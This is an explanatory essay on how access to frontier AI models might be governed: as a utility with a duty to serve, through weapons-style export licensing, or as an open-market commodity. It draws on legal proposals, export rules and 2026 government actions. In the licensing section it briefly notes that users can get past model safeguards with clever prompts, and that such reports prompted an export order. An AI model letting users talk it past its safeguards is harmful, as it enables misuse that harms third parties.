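# Forecasting whether access to frontier AI will be governed like a utility, a weapon or a commodity

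## What it means to govern access to frontier AI

Access to frontier AI is the ability of people, firms and governments to use the most capable AI models available. Until 2026, the companies that built these models decided almost alone who could use them. Governments now take part in that decision, and officials, lawyers and the companies disagree about which older rules the new ones should resemble. The new rules could follow those for utilities, such as telephone companies, which had to serve every paying customer; those for weapons, whose makers need government permission to export; or those for commodities, whose sellers can usually choose their customers.

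### Models, weights and hosted access

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train it on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training sets its *weights*, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it.

*Frontier AI*, a UK government discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines a *frontier model* as a general-purpose model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its day. This excludes narrow systems, however powerful, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. According to the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the US companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in building frontier models. Meta, Microsoft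 and Nvidia are also working on them, as are Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

Most customers have *hosted access* to AI models, meaning the model runs on its provider's servers and customers reach it through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. They never hold the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) places release options on a seven-step scale. The scale runs from models that outsiders cannot use, through access by app, by API and by APIs that let customers train the model further for their own purposes, to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and reuse without restriction.

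The step on this scale that matters most to a government is the one from hosted access to downloadable weights. A provider that hosts a model can monitor how customers use it, refuse requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Nobody can do that once the weights are public. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which stops casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined user can find or keep another copy and can also remove the safeguards. A government can therefore change its rules on hosted access at any time, but a rule on open weights has to take effect before release.

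### Who decides whether a customer gets a model

Developers usually govern access to their own frontier models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5.2 is available only to organisations that apply through a verification programme for security teams or life scientists. Both have the same list price, so access to Mythos 5.2 depends on who the buyers are and what they want the model for. OpenAI has a similar arrangement. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), only vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners get unrestricted use of OpenAI's models with strong hacking skills.

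Many businesses buy access to frontier AI through a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which rents out computing power and resells other companies' models. The cloud company adds its own terms and checks.

Governments began to intervene in access to frontier AI in 2026. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. Later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the Trump administration's request, and Anthropic announced that the administration had approved a limited release of its strongest cybersecurity model (AsiaOne, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun to choose which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had made until then. The CNBC story, *The Trump administration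 is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also reports a White House official's denial that it approves private companies' releases. Companies meanwhile competed to become *trusted partners*, organisations that may use a model before, or instead of, the general public. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* called membership possibly one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Li (2026), in *AI's new gatekeepers*, describes governments in the United States and China as wanting a say in when frontier models come out and who may use them.

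### Two tests and four regimes

Most possible arrangements can be classified by whether they include a *permission requirement* and whether they include a *duty to serve*. A permission requirement is a binding rule or order that makes releasing or supplying a model depend on government approval. A duty to serve is a binding rule that a provider must supply all eligible customers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Either can exist without the other, so there are four possible regimes.

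| Regime | Permission requirement | Duty to serve | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open market | No | No | Wheat |
| Licensed access | Yes | No | Missile parts |
| Utility access | No | Yes | Telephone service |
| Licensed utility | Yes | Yes | Nuclear power |

A wheat farmer can sell a harvest without anyone's approval and can turn down any buyer. A maker of missile parts needs a government licence to export them but can still decline an order. In the classic American system, a telephone company had to connect anyone in its area who paid the published rate, without consulting the government about each new subscriber. The owner of a nuclear power station needs a licence to build and run it and, if the owner is also the local electricity utility, must supply every household on its lines.

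Both definitions depend on the word *binding*. Anthropic screens applicants for Mythos strictly but voluntarily, so a country where every developer vetted its customers this way would still have an open market. Disclosure rules do not change the regime either. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, but they need no approval to release a model.

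Government requests are harder to classify. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2 June 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, and can choose those partners together with the government. The same section disclaims any authority to create a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts this disclaimer and describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. The Center for American Progress disagrees, arguing that once the Commerce Department had taken Anthropic's models offline, every later request carried an implied threat, which left the framework voluntary in name only.

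Under the definition above, a legally binding order counts as a permission requirement, but a request that a company could lawfully refuse does not. The drawback is that a market in which officials quietly pick the customers can be classified as a commodity market, like the market for wheat. The advantage is that outsiders can usually find out whether an order exists, whereas they cannot measure how threatened a chief executive feels.

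A duty to serve also has limits, which is why the definition covers only *eligible* customers. A telephone company could cut off a subscriber who did not pay. An AI provider under a duty to serve could presumably still refuse someone who broke its safety rules, as long as it applied the same rules to everyone. In a licensed utility, the government would decide which models may be sold, or who qualifies to buy them, and the provider would then have to sell to everyone who qualifies.

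Two outcomes lie outside the grid. Under state ownership, the government runs the models and decides who gets access as their owner, so there is no private seller to license or oblige to serve customers. Under a ban on development, nobody builds the next model, so access to it never needs governing. A forecaster who divides all the probability among the four regimes implicitly gives both outcomes zero probability.

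### Why one label rarely fits everything

An AI service reaches its user through several layers of suppliers. Chip companies sell processors. Cloud companies install them in data centres and rent them out. Developers train models and hold the weights, and they or their cloud partners sell hosted access. Application firms build products on these models, such as software that drafts contracts. Rules already differ between layers. Since 2022 the United States has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China, while a firm that sells contract-drafting software at home needs no such approval.

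Proposals for new rules also apply to different layers of the technology. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, summarise a 2023 plan in which Microsoft asked for one licence to deploy a model and another for the data centres that train it, and for providers to be required to know their cloud, their customers and their content. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), writing in the *Wisconsin Law Review* about how open AI should be, instead divide the technology into computing power, data, source code, weights and system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model). Under either division, a government could control chips as it controls missile parts and leave finished applications to the market.

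Rules can also differ by customer. According to the announcements collected on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic first offered an earlier version, Mythos 5, to a small group of vetted partners. The model then became unavailable, and after the US government's approval the company restored it for a set of US organisations. At that point an approved American firm could use the model, but a foreign firm with the same needs and willingness to pay could not. A government that sorts buyers into citizens, allies and adversaries may end up running an open market for one group and licensed access for another, even though both use the same weights on the same servers.

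The third source of variation is time. A rule that covers only the most capable models applies to different products each year as new models are released. A model that needed approval at launch may be an ordinary purchase two generations later, depending on how the law defines "frontier."

### The trouble with defining "frontier" in law

Legislators have tried three kinds of definition of frontier AI. One is relative. The British wording of 2023, for example, covers any model that matches the best available. This kind of definition never goes out of date, but a developer about to start training cannot be sure whether its model will qualify, because that depends on what rivals have released by the time the model is finished.

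Most statutes define frontier AI by the computing power used in training. The text of SB 53, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 calculations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take just under four months to reach it. California reserves its strictest duties for developers that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Michelle Lopes Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, New York and Illinois use the same training threshold as California, while the European Union uses a lower one of 10^25. In the EU, however, that number creates only a presumption, which a developer can rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

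A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can work out in advance whether a training run will cross it, but it becomes outdated. The Biden administration first used 10^26 operations in 2023, when no model on the market had reached that level. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, was the first to cross it, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado also sees the number losing its link to capability. Training methods are becoming more efficient, and a developer can *distil* a strong model by training a small one to imitate it at a fraction of the cost. New York dropped its coverage of distilled models when it amended its law in March 2026. Newer reasoning models also do much of their computing when they answer a question, which a count of training operations misses. As a result, two models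 with the same abilities can fall under different rules.

Executive Order 14409 defines frontier models by what they can do. A "covered frontier model" is one whose hacking skills pass a threshold on classified tests, as determined by the director of the National Security Agency, the US signals-intelligence agency. Of the possible definitions, this comes closest to the danger that worries the administration, but outsiders cannot check how it is applied. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expected the definition to emerge from the classified process, with no public rulemaking. In late July, Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, still listed the definition of a frontier model as an open question. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open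 Questions*, was still asking which models the framework covers.

Some laws provide a way to update their thresholds or definitions. The European Commission can amend the EU thresholds itself. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Maldonado proposes that Congress have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Until a definition like that exists, any prediction about "frontier models" has to define the term.

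### The case to forecast

Because rules can differ in so many ways, a forecast needs one fixed case. The most useful is an ordinary business's hosted access to the most capable US-made models. An ordinary business here means one without special standing, such as an insurer or a software firm, rather than a government agency or a trusted partner. Hosted access is how such a firm would normally use a frontier model. The case uses American models because the leading developers are American and the US government has direct power over them. "Most capable" means the best on offer at the time, so the models covered change as the frontier advances. For this customer, the two tests are whether the government must approve before a provider may sell the firm its newest model, and whether the law lets a provider refuse to sell to the firm.

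As of December 2026, neither answer looks likely to stay settled. The US government has shown that it will order a public model offline, and the framework it has used since then is secret. Pielemeier and colleagues found that the companies want different things from it. Anthropic asks for an agency with the power to block a dangerous release, Google wants developers to certify their own models to a supervised industry body, and Meta rejects review before release, arguing that even a month's delay could lose the United States its lead.

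## The case for treating access as a public utility

People who want AI governed as a public utility base their case on the power of the companies that sell it. Thousands of businesses depend on models owned by a handful of companies, which can raise a customer's price, slow its service or cut it off. American law has long had rules for firms in that position, such as railways and telephone companies. The fullest argument for applying those rules to AI is *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, by the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024). They want regulators to act before abuses happen, because antitrust suits tend to come too late, and they expect the firms that build on AI models to innovate more as a result.

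Companies that sell AI also call it a utility. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026), a primer on the subject, opens with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he sees "a future where intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". Altman was describing a business model in which people buy AI by the meter from companies such as his. A launderette also charges by use, but it can set its own prices and opening hours. A utility in the legal sense has obligations to the people it serves, which Altman did not mention in that remark.

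### How far a hosted model resembles a utility

In Sitaraman's account, courts and legislatures decided which businesses counted as utilities by family resemblance, without a fixed test. Over the years they included pipelines, telephones, banks, wharves, slaughterhouses and blacksmiths who shod horses. These businesses tend to provide inputs to many other activities, sell services rather than goods, and face weak competition.

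Hosted models are plainly inputs to other businesses. According to Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, nine in ten companies in the summer 2025 class of the startup incubator Y Combinator were built around AI from the start, and nearly all of those relied on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. An insurer can use a model to read claims and a software firm can use the same model to write code, much as both use electricity for different purposes. It is less clear that the *newest* model is essential. Utility law guaranteed ordinary telephone and electric service, and a firm may not need this year's model if last year's can do its work.

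Hosted access is also a service. Each answer comes from the provider's servers, so customers cannot stockpile answers before a price rise or buy them second-hand. Sitaraman traces much of a utility's power to the fact that nobody can trade a service as they would wheat. An open-weight model is more like a good, because its users keep their copies. The utility argument therefore applies mainly to models whose weights the developer keeps. However, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) point out in *AI Neutrality* that a developer could also discriminate through the licence terms on downloadable weights.

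On competition the resemblance is patchy. Sitaraman lists several things that can weaken it, and models have some of them:

- **Natural monopoly or oligopoly**, where one or a few firms can efficiently supply the whole market. Training a leading model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and answering one more question costs little, so this fits, though for several firms rather than one.
- **Network effects**, where a service gains value as more people join. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, while a lone user of Claude would get much the same answers. Narechania and Sitaraman see a weaker version in models that improve with their users' data.
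- **Functional monopoly**, where a customer cannot practically leave its supplier. This depends on how much the customer has built around one model.
- **Interconnection**, as when postal services have to hand letters to each other. Models have little need of it. A business that uses Gemini loses nothing because its supplier uses GPT.

The test works by resemblance, so a mixed result does not rule AI out. Horseshoeing had no network effects either. But the case then depends heavily on switching costs and on how many good models are on sale, and both can change within a year.

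### What each tool would change for an AI provider

Public utility law is a set of separate tools, and regulators have combined them differently in each industry. The tool closest to a duty to serve is the *non-discrimination* or equal-access rule, which requires a company to serve every customer, with limited exceptions, and to charge similar customers similar prices. Historically, companies filed their prices with a regulator and could not depart from them. Narechania and Sitaraman regard the price rule as essential to the access rule, because a company could otherwise turn a customer away by quoting an absurd price. Under such a rule, an AI provider could not negotiate private discounts or choose who gets a new model first. It could still build its own applications, but it would have to supply competing ones on the same terms.

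Under *rate regulation*, a public body sets a price low enough to stop the firm from exploiting its position and high enough to give investors a reasonable return. Electricity commissions can spread the cost of a power station over decades, but a frontier model may have a successor within months. A commission would therefore have to decide how much of the cost of training and failed experiments each month's customers should pay. Ramzanali and Rajan leave price-setting out of their proposal.

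A *structural separation* bars a firm from certain lines of business. With one exception, the Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped railways from carrying goods for companies in which they had a stake, so that they had no reason to favour their own freight. Narechania and Sitaraman would separate cloud computing from the layers above it. Google could run its cloud business or develop Gemini, but not both. OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend on big technology companies for much of their computing power, would gain suppliers with no competing model. A separation between models and applications would hurt them more, because they would lose ChatGPT and Claude Code.

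Separation is attractive because a regulator can easily see whether a company owns a model business. Detecting subtle favouritism takes audits, or complaints from customers who are afraid to offend their supplier. But a separated company can still turn customers away, so Narechania and Sitaraman also recommend requiring equal access where the company dominates its market.

*Interoperability* rules make it easier for customers to change providers. Telephone companies, for example, had to let customers keep their numbers when they switched. The AI equivalent would be a common API, which would let a firm move software built for an OpenAI model to a Google one at little cost. Narechania and Sitaraman also consider a much more demanding rule that would make competitors improve a shared model together while each keeps its own data.

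*Entry licensing* fits awkwardly with the rest. Narechania and Sitaraman (2023) gave entry restrictions and licences their own section in a draft of the article, but the published version has no such section. It only suggests in passing that licensing everyone who uses a cloud service or model could restrict use to people with training, at the risk of raising barriers to entry. A licence to sell or release models, combined with equal access, would produce a licensed utility rather than utility access.

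With a *public option*, the government sets up its own service alongside the private ones. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a public cloud, which would give researchers affordable computing power and put some pressure on private prices. Sitaraman and Pascal, in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, go further and want the government to own data centres, train models and hire the necessary staff. They say the existing federal pilot, the National AI Research Resource, is not truly public, and Narechania and Sitaraman worry that it could end up buying computing power from the same few companies. A public option would leave private providers free to refuse customers but give those customers an alternative, which helps with frontier access only if the government's model keeps up with the private ones.

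*Universal service* is for people who would otherwise go without. Tech Policy Press' *To Avoid a Tokenocracy, Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* contains a detailed plan for a "Token Floor", named after the small chunks of text by which providers meter use. Congress would create an AI Access Fund, the Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified providers, and each recipient would get a monthly allowance to spend on any certified model. The money could come from a levy on large frontier developers or from the existing fund that subsidises telecommunications. Wheeler, in *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, also doubts that falling prices alone will close the gap in access. A scheme like the Token Floor subsidises buyers and need not compel any seller, so it could operate in an open market.

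### A worked example: early access and a refused rival

Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted sample legislation that can be used to check how a neutrality rule would treat particular decisions. Suppose a developer finishes a strong new model and, for two months, sells it only to forty chosen partners, including a legal-software company in which the developer owns shares. The developer also puts the model into its own coding tool and refuses an order from a rival developer with a competing coding tool.

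The draft prohibits "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers in price, access, speed, usage limits and available model versions. It also covers customers that the provider owns, invests in or partners with.

| Developer's decision | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a model with strong hacking skills to vetted security teams first | Allowed | Other buyers are not similarly situated if the vetting reflects a real risk |
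| Gives the legal-software company the model before its competitors | Forbidden | It favours a firm in which the developer has a stake |
| Upgrades its own coding tool two months before others can use the model | Forbidden without a good justification | The rule covers the developer's own products |
| Refuses the rival because it is a rival | Forbidden | Rivalry is not a reasonable ground |
| Refuses a firm under US sanctions | Allowed | The draft has an express exception |
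| Runs short of computing power and serves affiliated firms first | Forbidden | The draft bans this by name |
| Charges everyone more for faster service | Allowed | Price tiers are lawful if they do not discriminate unreasonably |
| Keeps the model in the laboratory and sells it to nobody | Allowed | The rule concerns how a provider treats its customers |

As the last row shows, a developer could still hold back its best model indefinitely under the proposal. Ramzanali and Rajan modelled their main clause on section 202 of the Communications Act of 1934, which prohibits unreasonable discrimination by telephone and telegraph carriers. Their draft has no equivalent of section 201, which obliges carriers to provide service on reasonable request.

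The draft also does not address rivals that want to train their own models on the answers they buy. The developer would have to argue that such a customer is not similarly situated to an ordinary software firm, and an agency or court would have to decide whether that was a real reason or an excuse.

Something close to the refusal has already happened. Windsurf made a coding tool whose default model was a version of Claude. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models. A spokesperson cited the need to save capacity for sustainable partnerships, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd" to be selling Claude to OpenAI. Some frustrated users left for competing tools. Ramzanali and Rajan conclude that their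 rule would have forbidden the cut-off. They also note that the sale to OpenAI fell through and that Windsurf later offered more than 20 models, including Anthropic's. Anthropic clearly had the power to hurt a customer, but the episode is weaker evidence that it could have put one out of business.

### Objections from competition, safety and speech

The usual economic objection is that utilities were monopolies, while AI has several competing developers, any of which may overtake the leader. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that a market can have a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for a few months after a major release. They think this could be worse for customers than an ordinary monopoly, because small leads compound quickly in a fast-moving field, and a model that could improve itself might turn a short lead into a permanent one. Their argument holds only if the leader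 is far enough ahead during those months that the runner-up is not an adequate substitute. Three companies took 88% of business spending on model APIs in 2025, according to the venture firm Menlo Ventures, but their combined share does not show that customers depend on any one of them.

Narechania and Sitaraman also reject the hope that open models will supply the missing competition. Models called "open" vary in how open they are, some licences forbid using a model to challenge its owner, and a dominant firm can use openness to extend its platform, as Google did with Android. Their main point is that whoever runs an open model still needs chips and cloud services from a few large companies. That is a good argument for regulating the cloud but a weaker one for regulating developers, since a customer with downloaded weights no longer needs a developer's permission.

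Safety is the objection with the most force in 2026, when developers hold back models because of what some customers might do with them. A duty to serve that ignored this would be reckless, and its advocates do not propose one. Carriers at common law could refuse dangerous goods. Ramzanali and Rajan exempt customers under the control of foreign adversaries, customers whom the government has identified as security or law-enforcement risks, and steps against fraud and other malicious activity. (Their last exemption needs redrafting: read literally, it frees providers from having to protect against such activity rather than permitting them to do so.)

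The exceptions do not remove the difficulty, because somebody has to judge whether a safety refusal is sincere. In 2009 the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates US railways, told Union Pacific that it had to quote rates for hauling chlorine, a gas that can kill people for miles around if a tank car ruptures. The railway had wanted to refuse some long shipments, but the Board held that its duty as a carrier covered them. An AI developer under a similar duty might have to explain to an agency why a customer it distrusts is too dangerous to supply. In Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, Matt Huber and Holly Buck begin with a report that models were close to helping novices create biological threats, and they also want large AI systems to offer reasonable rates and access. Preventing such misuse while guaranteeing access would require a regulator to decide which customers are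 eligible, and if it approves them in advance, the result is a licensed utility.

The constitutional objection is that a developer's choices about its model are speech. Texas and Florida passed laws in 2021 to limit how large social media companies moderate posts, and Texas declared the platforms common carriers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for fuller analysis. But the majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts in a feed, and that a state may not override those choices to achieve what it thinks is a better balance of views. The majority did not rely on the common-carrier label. Justice Thomas, who agreed only with the outcome, urged the lower courts to consider the label seriously.

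Deciding how a model answers and what it refuses looks much like editing, but an access rule can leave those decisions to the developer. Under Ramzanali and Rajan's draft, a developer could train its model to refuse any topic, as long as it sold the same model to every similar customer. Some supporters of equal access insist on this distinction. Free Press, an advocacy group that campaigns for net neutrality, told the Federal Trade Commission in July 2026 that the agency has no authority to dictate AI outputs (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood 2026, *Comments of Free Press*).

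Speech rights do not always defeat a duty to carry. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that made cable companies carry local television stations, although cable companies have speech rights. Courts have not settled whether AI output counts as its developer's speech. Justice Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody* about moderation by AI, and in 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A developer would have its best case if it refused service on principle, for example because it did not want its model to write a particular party's campaign messages. A ban on secret discounts would be much easier to defend in court than a rule overriding that refusal.

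Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025), in *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, avoid most of the speech problem by proposing to regulate cloud computing rather than the services that run on it. They attribute the legal trouble over search and social media to personalisation, since a classic carrier gives everyone the same service. Computing power is uniform and easy to meter, so they would put cloud companies under state utility commissions, with rules on public prices, non-discrimination and interoperability. This would protect an AI startup from its cloud company, but it would not help an insurer that a model developer had turned away.

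### From privilege to right

Another argument for utility access concerns users rather than the seller's power. Reslan, Malfacini and Chen (2026), in *Access to Generative AI*, write that many technologies begin as a privilege of the rich and become a right once people cannot take a meaningful part in society without them. They ask whether generative AI is on the same path. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) argues for a right to AI on the grounds that its outputs derive largely from knowledge the public produced. The paper pairs equal access with limits on the resources AI consumes, so that today's users do not exhaust what later generations need. South Korea already treats AI as a basic right, according to Bordoloi's *South Korea Made Generative AI a Citizen's Right* (2026).

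A government can honour a right of access to AI without imposing a duty to serve on companies, by paying for subscriptions or running its own model. Public Knowledge's *2024 Public AI White Paper* takes the second approach, with universal access to publicly funded AI as one of its three essential features. The argument for such a right also concerns what everyone needs, which is usually an adequate service, so it offers little support to a company that wants the best model available.

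### Proposals for public ownership

Some politicians want the public to own part of the AI companies. Abdul for Senate's *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a campaign platform, cites as precedents the veto that American utility commissions hold over major company decisions and Norway's seats on the board of Equinor, its energy company. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill on 18 June 2026 that would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on the stock of the largest AI companies. The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund under an Independent Commission for Democratic AI, and Sanders estimates the fund at about $7 trillion (The Next Web, 2026). He wants the government to use its votes and equal representation on each board to block harmful decisions (Fox Business, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to take 50% stake in AI companies*). According to Quartz (2026), companies with both AI and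 other businesses would have to separate them.

The idea of a public stake has support well beyond the left. Newsday reported that Trump and Altman had both shown interest in one, though Sanders goes much further. Altman proposes a fund that would distribute the gains from AI but would not change who controls access.

Todd Tucker, who defends public equity, thinks democratic control is a better reason for Sanders's plan than the money. *Would Public Ownership Push Us Towards AI Sovereignty?* (2026), a sceptic's reply, predicts bureaucratic control instead, with a few officials making technical decisions in private. The sceptic also expects foreign customers, who already fear that Washington could cut them off, to trust a partly government-owned OpenAI even less. A half-owned company could formally remain in an open market while its government directors decided who got the next model.

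### Which bills contain a duty to serve

Ramzanali and Rajan cite no congressional bill written specifically to impose a duty to serve on AI developers. The closest they cite is the American Innovation and Choice Online Act of 2022, which would ban large platforms from favouring their own products. Congress has not passed it. They think it would probably cover AI models, but only after the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department had jointly designated a company's service. Sanders's bill, as his office describes it in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, would change who owns the companies without imposing a duty to serve.

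Europe's Digital Markets Act already prohibits designated platforms from favouring their own services and from discriminating over access, but Ramzanali and Wheeler report that the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission could try to write a neutrality rule under its existing powers, though Ramzanali and Rajan expect a court challenge. They consider a statute the most direct route, and a state could pass one before Congress does. California enacted its own net neutrality law in 2018, after federal regulators had repealed theirs, and a federal appeals court let it stand in 2022.

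## The case for licensing access as with weapons

Supporters of licensing worry that customers could use AI to harm other people, while supporters of utility access worry about what AI companies can do to their customers. A model that finds unknown flaws in software, or guides a user through growing a pathogen, could let a few people cause harm that only states could once cause. Only a handful of companies sell such models, and because they run them on their own servers, they can cut off a dangerous customer within minutes. Governments license missile exports with less control, since they can rarely get a missile back once it has left the country.

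### Why a model might count as a weapon

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the best-known version of the argument. It was written by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, which has peaceful uses but can also kill on a huge scale. It proposes keeping AI's dangerous abilities from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track high-end AI chips much as they track fissile material, and developers would guard their models' weights against theft. AI companies would detect and refuse malicious requests, as firms that make DNA to order screen for known pathogens.

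Hendrycks and colleagues' example for biology is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. They argue that a similar group with AI could do far worse because pathogens, unlike nerve gas, replicate. Their description of the cult as having limited expertise understates its abilities. Aum had trained chemists and its own factory, yet its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed. The argument is stronger if the cult lacked knowledge, which a model could now supply, than if it lacked laboratory skill, where a model helps less. Hendrycks and colleagues also report that some models without safeguards already outscored experts on several virology benchmarks in early 2025, but those tests measure knowledge more than laboratory skill.

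The evidence on hacking is stronger, and most of it is newer than their paper. The law firm HSF Kramer cites 2026 reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found flaws in widely used IT systems that human researchers had missed for decades.

Defenders can use the same model to find and fix those flaws, so the case for restriction depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Hendrycks and colleagues would spread a dual-use technology widely if it favours defence and restrict it if it favours catastrophic attack. They concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can resist attacks well. Power grids and water plants are more exposed, because operators cannot easily stop them for repairs and some of their software comes from companies that no longer exist. On this reasoning, a licence for hacking ability could be temporary, giving defenders time to patch first. A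 licence for biological ability would have to last much longer, because human immunity cannot be updated as quickly as software.

Licensing is practical to enforce because there are few suppliers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five, few enough for a regulator to know each one well. Access to a hosted model is also easier to revoke than access to arms, because the company only has to close an account. After supplying Afghan fighters with Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in the 1980s, the CIA spent tens of millions of dollars in the 1990s trying to buy back those that were left. A bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new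 bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order would do little about a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

The non-proliferation argument is about keeping AI from terrorists. To justify requiring a customer such as an insurer to get a licence, it also needs the premise that AI companies cannot reliably stop misuse themselves. A developer with reliable safeguards could sell to everyone and refuse the few dangerous requests, so the user's identity matters much more when users can talk their way past the safeguards. The case for licensing customers therefore weakens as safeguards improve. Reports that users could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 led to the export order of June 2026.

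### How a weapons licence works

An American company that wants to sell thermal-imaging cameras to a buyer in Norway first checks whether they are on a *control list*. The State Department keeps the US Munitions List for military items, and the Commerce Department keeps the Commerce Control List, mostly for dual-use ones. The entries describe technical features, and for a dual-use item the destination helps determine whether the seller needs a licence. Commerce can also require a licence for an export that would not otherwise need one by sending the individual company an *is-informed letter*.

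The company then files an application naming the buyer, the final user, any intermediaries and the intended use. For dual-use items, Commerce can consult the State, Defense and Energy departments, and a 1995 executive order gives the government 90 days to decide or pass the case to the president. Officials check the parties against lists of restricted firms and people. They may ask for a signed statement of how the buyer will use the cameras, or visit the buyer before or after delivery.

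A licence can carry conditions, such as a ban on resale. It usually lasts four years, and the Commerce Department can suspend or revoke it without notice. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules on dual-use exports risks up to 20 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million and the loss of the right to export.

Each step has a counterpart for AI, but the fit is much better for hosted access than for weights.

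| Step | Hosted access | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Control list | A test of dangerous abilities, or a limit on training compute, marks the models that need a licence | The same, although users can add abilities after release |
| Application | The developer applies for each model or each class of customer | The developer applies before transferring or publishing the weights |
| Checks on user and use | Identity checks at sign-up, then monitoring of requests | Possible for a private transfer; a public download has no named recipient |
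| Conditions | Usage caps, logging, approved staff only | Security rules for a private recipient; none that bind after publication |
| Revocation | The provider closes the account | Recipients keep their copies |
| Penalties | Fall on a few known companies | Fall on the publisher; anonymous copiers are out of reach |

A licensed model would in one respect be easier to police than a licensed camera, because an AI provider can monitor its customers' requests every day, while an arms inspector visits a buyer occasionally, if at all. But the provider would then be doing surveillance for the government, and an insurer that sends medical claims to a model might reasonably object.

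The number of customers is a bigger problem. The Commerce Department handles some tens of thousands of licence applications a year, while a popular AI service has millions of users, nearly all of them harmless. Officials could not examine each user, but they could license the model once for everybody, or exempt whole classes of customer and examine only the rest.

Governments could also license only the dangerous capabilities. Export controls do this with satellite navigation: a hiker can buy a GPS receiver freely, but one built to work at missile speeds needs a licence. Anthropic makes a similar split by selling Fable to anyone and Mythos only to vetted organisations. The comparison is weakest on tampering, because a clever prompt may be enough to get past a model's refusals, while removing a receiver's speed limit takes engineering. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier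 AI Regulation*, would rather apply existing law to particular applications in particular industries, and doubts that blanket rules on which customers an AI company may serve would gain much support.

Under the *deemed export* rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. A multinational with a licence for its Chicago office might need another before a French engineer there could use the same model. The June 2026 order covered foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Legion, a legal-technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government over the lost access.

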